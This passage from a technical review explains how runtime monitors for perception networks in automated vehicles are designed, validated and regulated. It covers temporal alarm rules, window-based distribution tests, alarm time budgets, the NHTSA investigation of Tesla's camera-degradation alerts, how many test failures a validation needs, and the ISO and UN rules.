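A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If ordinary inputs have independent p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the factor averages exactly 1, so the product does not grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 1,000 is then at most 1 in 1,000, however long the drive. To get independent, evenly spread p-values, the monitor has to compare each frame with the calibration data and all earlier frames of the drive.

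The guarantee for the whole drive makes the alarm slow to respond after a long stretch of ordinary driving. The factors average 1, but most are below 1, so in ordinary driving the product shrinks towards zero. After ten uneventful minutes, a run of p-values of 0.01 would need about 72 seconds to bring it up to 1,000. Resetting the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1 prevents this delay, but the guarantee then covers the average time between false alarms, which is at least as many frames as the limit. At 10 frames per second, a limit of one million gives an average of at least about 28 hours between false alarms, and p-values of 0.01 reach it in nine frames.

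Correlation between neighbouring frames also breaks this guarantee. If an ordinary tunnel gives every frame a p-value of 0.04, the product passes one million in 1.6 seconds. The monitor could read one frame per second, but collecting nine suspicious frames would then take about nine seconds.

One can also treat the sum or product as a single score and apply the conformal formula to its highest value in each ordinary calibration drive. The formula then remains valid even if the frames within a drive are dependent.

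### Comparing a window with the training data

The methods so far judge each frame before combining the results. SafeML, which Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead compares a whole window of recent inputs with the training data, using standard statistical distances. One of these, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, is the largest gap, over all values *x*, between the shares of training values and recent values below *x*. It ranges from 0, when the two distributions match, to 1, when they don't overlap.

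A window of frames can reveal changes that no single frame would. If a camera slowly loses contrast, every frame may stay within the usual range while the whole distribution shifts. But a short window differs from the training data by chance alone, so the method depends on how many samples the window contains. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) gives a procedure for choosing the number of samples and the distance threshold, and demonstrates it on traffic signs and in the CARLA simulator.

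With a large training set and *n* independent recent frames, the distance threshold for a 5% false alarm rate per window is about 1.36/√*n*, which is 0.43 for one second of driving (10 frames) and 0.14 for ten seconds (100 frames). If a normally distributed value shifts by half a standard deviation, the true distance is about 0.2, and the threshold falls to that level only at 46 frames. Even then, a 5% false alarm rate over 4.6-second windows would mean 39 false alarms an hour. Keeping false alarms to one in 28 hours requires a window of about 120 frames, or 12 seconds.

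These figures are optimistic, because 120 neighbouring frames contain much less information than 120 independent ones. A large change registers sooner, before bad frames have filled the window. Distances over a window therefore work for fog, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar region, but are too slow for a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

### Scores with different speeds

When a monitor uses several scores, combining them before or after counting consecutive flagged frames can change whether it raises an alarm. Suppose an ensemble flags frames 1, 3 and 5, and a lidar check flags frames 2, 4 and 6. If the designer applies an OR rule to each frame and then requires three flagged frames in a row, the alarm comes at frame 3. If the designer instead requires three in a row from a single score, these six frames don't trigger an alarm.

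Giving each score its own rule still makes sense when some scores need more time than others. An object detected by lidar in the vehicle's path may justify an alarm after a few frames, while a check for fog can take ten seconds. If one score causes a false alarm every 28 hours and another every 35, an OR rule, which raises an alarm when either score does, causes one about every 16 hours, or less often if some false alarms coincide.

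*ReAP*, the robotics monitor that raises an alarm for either current failure or predicted risk, also varies its thresholds over time. Its scores change between phases of a task even when the robot succeeds, so a fixed threshold would be too strict in some phases and too loose in others. The designer uses successful runs to calibrate a separate threshold for each score at each moment. A moment can be defined by the number of steps so far, the share of the run completed, or one of a few stages.

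The results below are for OpenVLA, a robot-control model, on simulated tasks. They are derived from the published averages over five threshold settings. FIPER, an earlier monitor, also combines two kinds of score, one for the novelty of the image and one for the uncertainty of the planned action.

| Monitor | Failed runs caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Share of the run before the alarm, if caught |
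|---|---|---|---|
| Current failure only | 70% | 21% | 21% |
| Predicted risk only | 76% | 23% | 21% |
| Either (*ReAP*) | 81% | 27% | 17% |
| FIPER | 69% | 7% | 73% |

Using both scores caught more failures and gave slightly earlier alarms, but it also raised more false alarms. FIPER was much more selective but reacted late. A monitor can also look fast only because it raises alarms all the time. In a test with another robot-control model, the monitor with the earliest alarms had a balanced accuracy of 0.531, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

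Nobody marked when each failure began, so an alarm that came before anything had gone wrong counts as an early success if the run later failed. This probably makes every monitor's timing look better than it is. The time-varying thresholds are also harder to use in a car, because a drive has no fixed length or sequence of phases. A designer would have to set them according to the situation instead, for example with one threshold for approaching a junction and another for open motorway.

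### The time budget

An alarm is in time if the response can finish before the harm occurs. Once trouble begins, the score has to change, the temporal rule has to accumulate enough evidence, the vehicle has to issue an alert or command, and the driver or the brakes have to act.

For a stationary obstacle ahead, the time left for the monitor is

*D*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*) − *r*

Here *D* is the distance to the obstacle when the trouble begins, *v* is the vehicle's speed, *a* is its braking deceleration and *r* is the time between the alarm and the start of braking. The table uses a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. It also uses illustrative response times of 0.3 seconds for automatic braking and 2.5 seconds for a driver to look up, understand the situation and brake.

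| Speed and distance | Time left with automatic braking | Time left with driver takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 90 km/h, 150 m | 3.2 s | 1.0 s |
| 90 km/h, 100 m | 1.2 s | None |
| 54 km/h, 100 m | 4.9 s | 2.7 s |

In the first row, the monitor has one second to raise an alarm if the driver is to take over in time. By the earlier calculation, requiring three suspicious frames in a row would catch 70% of failures within that second. In the second row, the car would hit the obstacle even if the alarm came immediately, so no monitor could alert a driver in time. EvoEye's monitor gave a median warning of 2.8 seconds at intersections, which would leave the same driver only 0.3 seconds to brake.

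Automatic braking leaves more time to collect evidence than a driver alert does, and it needs that time because needless emergency stops are risky. False alerts are less dangerous, but alerts have to come quickly, so more of them will be false. A designer can ease this conflict between speed and accuracy by having the car slow down on weak evidence and stop only on strong evidence. For the driver in the table, traveling at 54 km/h instead of 90 leaves enough time for the monitor to work.

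The driver may also not respond at all. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes a Tesla that struck a parked patrol car in California in October 2026. The driver reportedly told investigators that they had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on, but investigators have not confirmed that the system was active. If a driver may be asleep, the vehicle cannot rely on a takeover within any set time and must be able to respond on its own.

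### Tesla's degradation detection system

Tesla's FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras, and the driver must be ready to take over. In mid-2021, when Tesla began to drop radar, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view was too poor and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether that software fails to do so. The public record doesn't show which signals the software uses, so the case provides evidence about late and missing alarms but not about monitors that combine several scores.

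NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four reported crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports that the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall. The opening summary of NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

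In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. An alert half a second before impact may count as a detection in a frame-by-frame evaluation, but it comes too late to help the driver.

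Tesla began developing an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. When NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency's concerns cover both the original and updated versions, and it is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

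Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these documents, because the agency looked at crashes rather than at every occasion when glare or dust blinded the cameras. The documents don't give a false alarm rate either. The count of nine may be too low, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for such crashes.

In July 2026, the agency sent Tesla a detailed set of questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) divides the time budget into intervals and requests a figure for each:

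- from the moment an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage
- from first detection until an alert to the driver
- from the alert until the system disengages

The agency also asks how the system identifies obscured vision, whether by confidence scores, sensor status or other means, what confidence threshold triggers each alert, and which conditions the system can't recognise. For two components, called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, it requests the thresholds and the number of correct and incorrect detections. It asks whether Tesla changed those thresholds when it introduced a new way of processing camera signals, which Tesla says eliminates the effect of glare. The new processing could alter the scores and make the old thresholds unsuitable.

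The agency also wants details of every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause, including any effect on missed detections. It asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. A driver who is looking away can hear a chime but not see a message, so removing the chime could delay the driver's response even if the monitor reacted just as fast.

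Tesla had until 12 August to answer the questions about time intervals and detection logic. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight other questions, including some about alert thresholds, the individual crashes and false detections. Tesla's answers do not appear to be public, and Digital Trends' October chronology lists the March upgrade as the latest step in the investigation. The public may never see the answers in full. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire earlier response, so the agency has no public version of it.

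## Validating a monitor

NHTSA asked Tesla for detection counts and alert delays only after cars had crashed. A manufacturer needs such figures before release, measured on the complete monitor that will run in the car. Before the test, the designer fixes the scores, the rule that combines them, the thresholds and the rule that turns per-frame results into alarms, and states the detection rate and false alarm rate the monitor must reach. The designer then runs the monitor once on drives that were not used to build it. The monitor passes only if it reaches both rates in that run.

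The test drives also have to resemble the driving the vehicle will do. A thousand drives in one sunny city, for example, are weak evidence of how a monitor will perform in an ODD that includes winter nights. Guerin and colleagues require a test set that is large enough and has the same mix of conditions as the ODD. They assume this in their own experiments, but say that in practice the claim would need strong justification.

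### Splitting by drive and by place

Suppose a designer shuffles all the frames from a set of recordings and puts 80% of them in the training set. A typical test frame has two neighbours, each a tenth of a second away, and the chance that at least one of them is in the training set is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. If the detector missed a cyclist beside a red van for two seconds, the monitor can learn to associate that van with detector errors, and recognising the van will raise its test score.

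Splitting by whole drives prevents this unless several drives pass the same place. If a detector always misses pedestrians in front of a particular mural, a monitor that has learned to recognise the mural will do well on any drive along that street, but that won't help it in another town. This matters little for a shuttle that only uses that street, but the designer of a car for general sale should keep whole districts or cities out of the training data.

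Advani and colleagues, who kept related frames together, also checked how much one result depended on their definition of failure. Without retraining the LaneSegNet monitors, they raised the limit for an acceptable lane error from 0.3 to 0.75 metres. The share of frames that counted as failures fell from 80% to 14%, but the AUROC of the monitor that used internal values stayed between 0.70 and 0.78. This monitor therefore ranked frames similarly well across the definitions, although its false alarm rate at a fixed threshold would still change.

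### How many failures a test needs

If a monitor misses a share *m* of failures, the probability that it catches all *n* independent failures in a test is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To show at 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the test has to be large enough that a monitor with a miss rate of exactly 1% would pass at most 5% of the time. With 298 failures, such a monitor would pass slightly more than 5% of the time, and with 299 slightly less. So the test takes 299 failures without a single miss. A test that allows a few misses has to be larger:

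| Misses allowed | To show a miss rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 failures | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |

The designer has to choose the row before running the test. A good monitor is most likely to fail the smallest test. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 failures. It has a 57% chance of passing the test that uses 1,049 failures and allows up to five misses.

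The monitor that Cheng and colleagues built warned before all 25 simulated highway collisions, but a sample of that size shows only that its miss rate in that scenario is below about 11%. At the intersection, it missed one of 99 collisions, which puts the upper limit on its miss rate there at 4.7%.

For a monitor that catches far fewer failures, an interval is more informative. The monitor in the running example caught 120 of 200 failures, or 60%, which gives an exact 95% interval from 53% to 67%. The lower end is the detection rate at which a monitor would catch 120 or more failures only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would catch 120 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. A manufacturer that promised a detection rate of at least 60% has not shown that the monitor achieves it, because the true rate could plausibly be as low as 53%.

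The calculation assumes 200 independent failures. If they come from incidents of *k* frames each, and detections within an incident have a correlation of ρ, then

equivalent number of independent failures = (number of frames) / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

With ten incidents of 20 frames each and a correlation of 0.2 within incidents, the 200 frames carry about as much information as 42 independent failures. If the monitor always catches all the frames in an incident or none, they carry only as much as ten. Catching six of the ten incidents then gives a confidence interval of 26% to 88% for the detection rate, which is too wide to be of much use.

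False alarms are much easier to count. If a car drives *T* hours without a false alarm, the false alarm rate is below about 3/*T* per hour at 95% confidence, provided false alarms occur independently and at a steady rate. Showing that the rate is below one per 100 hours therefore takes about 300 hours of driving without a false alarm.

The main difficulty in validating a monitor is collecting enough failures. If a car has one independent, dangerous perception failure every 10,000 kilometres, collecting 299 of them takes about 3 million kilometres of driving. This distance grows as the driving model improves, because failures become rarer. Claims about specific conditions, such as fog or night driving, each require a separate set of failures from those conditions. Somebody also has to find the failures in the recordings, including those that caused neither an alarm nor an accident.

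### What artificial failures can replace

Simulation produces failures quickly and without danger. Cheng and colleagues used a simulator in which a scenario such as an unprotected intersection has adjustable settings, including where the other cars start, how fast they go and when they begin to move. The designer can run each combination of settings with and without the monitor. The simulator also records when any collision happens, so nobody has to label the frames by hand.

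The resulting miss rate applies only to the mix of settings that the designer chose. If half of the simulated cars run the junction at high speed, the miss rate depends heavily on a situation that may be rare on real roads. A search for the monitor's mistakes, like the one in EvoEye, deliberately skews the mix further. It is a good way to find weaknesses and training examples, but the share of misses among the runs it finds is not an estimate of the miss rate in traffic.

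Injected faults and corrupted images can cover hazards that ordinary recordings lack. Ferreira and colleagues insist on testing the monitor against every threat found in the safety analysis, because it may handle some much better than others. Noise, a rough version of fog, and sensor defects such as stuck or shifted pixels are easy to add to a recording. An overturned truck or a pedestrian in unfamiliar winter clothing is harder to add, since the image quality is fine and only the content is unusual. The designer has to stage or simulate such scenes, and can do so only for those that somebody thought of.

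Designers must corrupt test inputs more carefully for a monitor that uses several scores than for one that uses a single image. If they add fog to the camera images but not to the lidar points, a check that compares the sensors will catch missed objects that real fog might hide from both. If the added noise changes at random from frame to frame, the detector's boxes will flicker and a check over time will seem to work very well, but a real scratch on the lens stays in place and may not cause that flicker. Both mistakes make the scores seem more independent than they are.

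A designer can check the artificial data against a small amount of real data. For example, the monitor might catch 70% of failures in simulated fog but only 40% in real fog. The simulated runs may still help to compare two versions of the monitor, but the designer can't use the 70% figure in a safety argument. Artificial failures reduce the number of real failures a test needs, but the test still needs some. Artificial failures also can't show how often failures occur on the road or reveal hazards that nobody included.

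### Testing the vehicle with the monitor in the loop

A test on recorded data can show that a monitor rejects the right frames, but not what would have happened next, because the recorded car did not react to the alarm. In Advani and colleagues' audit, the best monitor for VAD rejected the most suspicious 20% of frames, and the failure rate fell from 31% to 17% on the frames that remained. But VAD never drove the car in that test, so the result doesn't show how many collisions the monitor would have prevented, or what the car should have done during the rejected frames.

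The general definition of safety gain by Guerin and colleagues covers the missing part. They average over all test scenarios:

safety gain = (safety with the monitor) − (safety without it)

In an invented example, a simulated car makes 1,000 drives and scores 1 for each drive without a collision and 0 otherwise. Without the monitor, 20 drives end in a collision. The monitor prevents 12 of these, but its needless braking causes 5 collisions on other drives. The safety gain is (12 − 5) / 1,000 = 0.007, compared with 0.012 if the designer counts only the prevented collisions. If the monitor caused 13 new collisions, the gain would be negative, a result the designer can't get by counting only frames.

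In the running example, the monitor catches 120 failures and raises 490 false alarms. If every alarm triggers the same response, the monitor improves safety only if responding to a false alarm is less than about a quarter as likely to cause harm as responding to a real failure is to prevent it (120/490 = 0.24). A brief reduction in speed probably meets this condition, but an emergency stop on a busy motorway may not.

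To measure the harm an alarm can cause, a test has to include whatever the vehicle's response can endanger. Other cars need to follow the test vehicle, some of them too closely. A handover test needs a driver who has been idle for half an hour, because a driver who expects the alert will take over much faster. The run also has to continue after the alarm. The earlier simulator test with a pedestrian between parked cars ended each run at the first stop, so it left out what happens after a needless stop.

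Some faults appear only when the monitor runs as part of the vehicle's control loop. If an alarm triggers hard braking, the car tips forward and the camera's view changes, which can raise the scores and keep the alarm on. A monitor that takes a few milliseconds on an idle desktop computer may take longer on a vehicle's computer that is also running the driving software.

A manufacturer can first run the monitor in shadow mode in ordinary cars, where it records its decisions without triggering any response. This measures the false alarm rate on real roads with almost no risk. The manufacturer can then test the responses in simulation and on a track, and finally on roads with a trained safety driver.

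### Standards and regulations

Hazards can come from parts that break or from parts that work as designed but not well enough. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, uses "functional safety" for protection against malfunctions and "operational safety" for protection against insufficient performance. Its examples for operational safety include missed and false detections, fog, rain and sunlight.

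The international standard ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, covers malfunctions. A company rates each hazard by its severity, how often the situation occurs and how well people can control it, then develops the monitor's hardware and software to a matching level from A to D. One of the standard's numerical targets is that, at level D, at most 1% of the failure rate of safety-related hardware may come from faults that can cause the hazard directly without a safety mechanism catching them. This target covers hardware defects such as a broken memory cell, but not a network that misses a pedestrian while its hardware is working correctly.

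ISO 21448, from 2022, covers such misses. It requires the company to look for conditions that trigger them, such as low sun, to test the dangerous scenarios it knows about, and to argue that the unknown ones are rare enough. The same analysis includes needless braking after a false detection. The company sets its own acceptance criteria and decides how much testing they need.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, adds requirements for training and test data, the safety argument about an AI component, and checks during operation. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and indicators that show during operation whether the safety case's assumptions still hold. None of these four documents sets a detection rate or false alarm rate for a monitor of neural-network predictions.

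The United Nations' vehicle forum adopted its first rules for complete automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places where an authority approves vehicles before sale, such as the EU and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, which each decide whether and how to make it law. Both require the manufacturer to show, with simulation, track tests and road tests, that the system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", rather than to meet fixed performance metrics.

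Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. In its notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), countries that use the other text are expected to start incorporating all or part of it into national law, or to explain in writing why they can't. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that China has described a national regulation based on the draft but with more detailed provisions.

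The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US carmakers' group that otherwise supports the rules, complained that the draft offered no objective way to measure the careful-driver standard and no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so a manufacturer could not tell when it had tested enough. Proposed guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, treats the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers explain how they apply it, and no approach is preferred. A guidance document dated 13 November went to the forum's session that month.

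For monitors, a fixed detection rate would be a poor rule anyway. If one model fails ten times as often as another, the same detection rate leaves ten times as many missed failures. The EU's performance requirements don't mention AI components at all, as Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, in *Tests and Audit Requirements*, point out, so they contain no separate target for such a monitor either. The manufacturer has to derive one from the safety of the whole vehicle, for example:

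allowed miss rate = (tolerable crashes per hour) / (dangerous failures per hour × share of missed failures that end in a crash)

Suppose the manufacturer tolerates one crash per million hours from missed pedestrians, the detector dangerously misses a pedestrian once every 1,000 hours, and one in 100 of the misses that the monitor fails to catch ends in a crash. The monitor can then fail to catch at most 0.000001 / (0.001 × 0.01) = 10% of the detector's misses. Catching all of 29 independent misses in a test would demonstrate this. If the detector missed a pedestrian every 100 hours instead, the limit would be 1% and the test would need 299 misses. The detector's miss rate and the fraction of uncaught misses that end in a crash are both uncertain estimates, and any crashes caused by false alarms must count toward the same crash limit.

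These UN rules apply to systems that do all of the driving. A separate UN rule for driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, keeps the driver responsible at all times. The safety argument for a monitor in a car with driver assistance therefore depends partly on how quickly the driver responds.

### Logging failures and watching for drift

The new UN rules also require manufacturers to monitor and report how their systems perform on the road, and to fit a device that stores safety-relevant data, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Official reports will contain only some of the information a monitor's designer needs. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation describes draft reporting criteria based on events such as an injury that needs medical attention or a car that needs towing. A near miss, in which the system fails to detect a pedestrian who jumps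 back in time, would meet neither of these criteria.

A car can easily log each alarm with the scores, the thresholds, the software version, the response and several seconds of sensor data from before and after. People can then judge which alarms were right. But these records don't include the failures that the monitor missed, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

Later events can reveal some of those failures. If the detector first reports a cyclist at 10 metres, it should probably have found the cyclist earlier, so the car can save the preceding seconds. Sudden braking, driver interventions and objects that only lidar registered are also good reasons to save a recording. This sample is biased towards misses that later events revealed, so the designer also needs a random sample of accepted frames. In the running example, the monitor accepted 9,390 frames, of which 80 were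 failures, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about nine failures. If failures tend to have high scores, sampling high-scoring frames more often finds more failures for the same labelling effort. Each of those frames then gets less weight in the calculation.

Drift is easier to track than failures because tracking it requires no labels. The designer can compare the distribution of each score, and the number of alarms per hour, with the values from the final test. A change in one car suggests a dirty or misaligned camera. A change in every car in one city suggests unfamiliar surroundings, and a change across the fleet on the day of an update suggests that the update caused it. A drop in alarms may mean that a score has stopped responding. To guard against this, the designer can regularly run a few stored failures through the monitor and check that it still rejects them.

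### Testing again after a change

Guerin and colleagues stress that a monitor's results apply only to one model and one set of operating conditions. The scores come from the network or its inputs, so a change to either can move them relative to the thresholds. Suppose the scores of both failures and correct predictions follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and an update shifts all of them by half of it:

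| Change in the scores | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation lower | 40% | 1.6% |
| None | 60% | 5% |
| Half a standard deviation higher | 77% | 13% |

The AUROC is the same in all three rows. As with the retrained lidar monitor, the designer has to set the thresholds again and then repeat the final test. This applies to new cameras, image processing and mounting positions, and to retrained networks. A wider ODD also needs new test drives, even if the software stays the same.

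If the network changes, the designer can run stored sensor data through the new version. A change of camera requires new drives, because the old images no longer show what the car will record. Each release also needs some fresh drives for its final test, because developers who reuse the same drives will gradually learn to pass the test on those drives specifically.

Updating the thresholds automatically in each car would avoid some of this work, but the car would then run a monitor that nobody has tested. According to Mondaq, the new UN rules prohibit self-modifying AI, which may rule out some designs of this kind. The EU rules provide for an identification number for the software relevant to a vehicle's approval. Recording this number with every alarm lets the manufacturer match each alarm to the software version that produced it.

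Improving a driving model can lower its monitor's detection rate even though the car becomes safer. For example, a monitor might catch 120 of a model's 200 failures, a detection rate of 60%. If the manufacturer then retrains the model on logged failures, and this fixes 100 of the failures the monitor caught but only 10 of the 80 it missed, the monitor catches 20 of the remaining 90, or 22%. But only 70 failures now get past the monitor, down from 80. After an update, the designer therefore has to compare the residual hazard as well as the detection rate.
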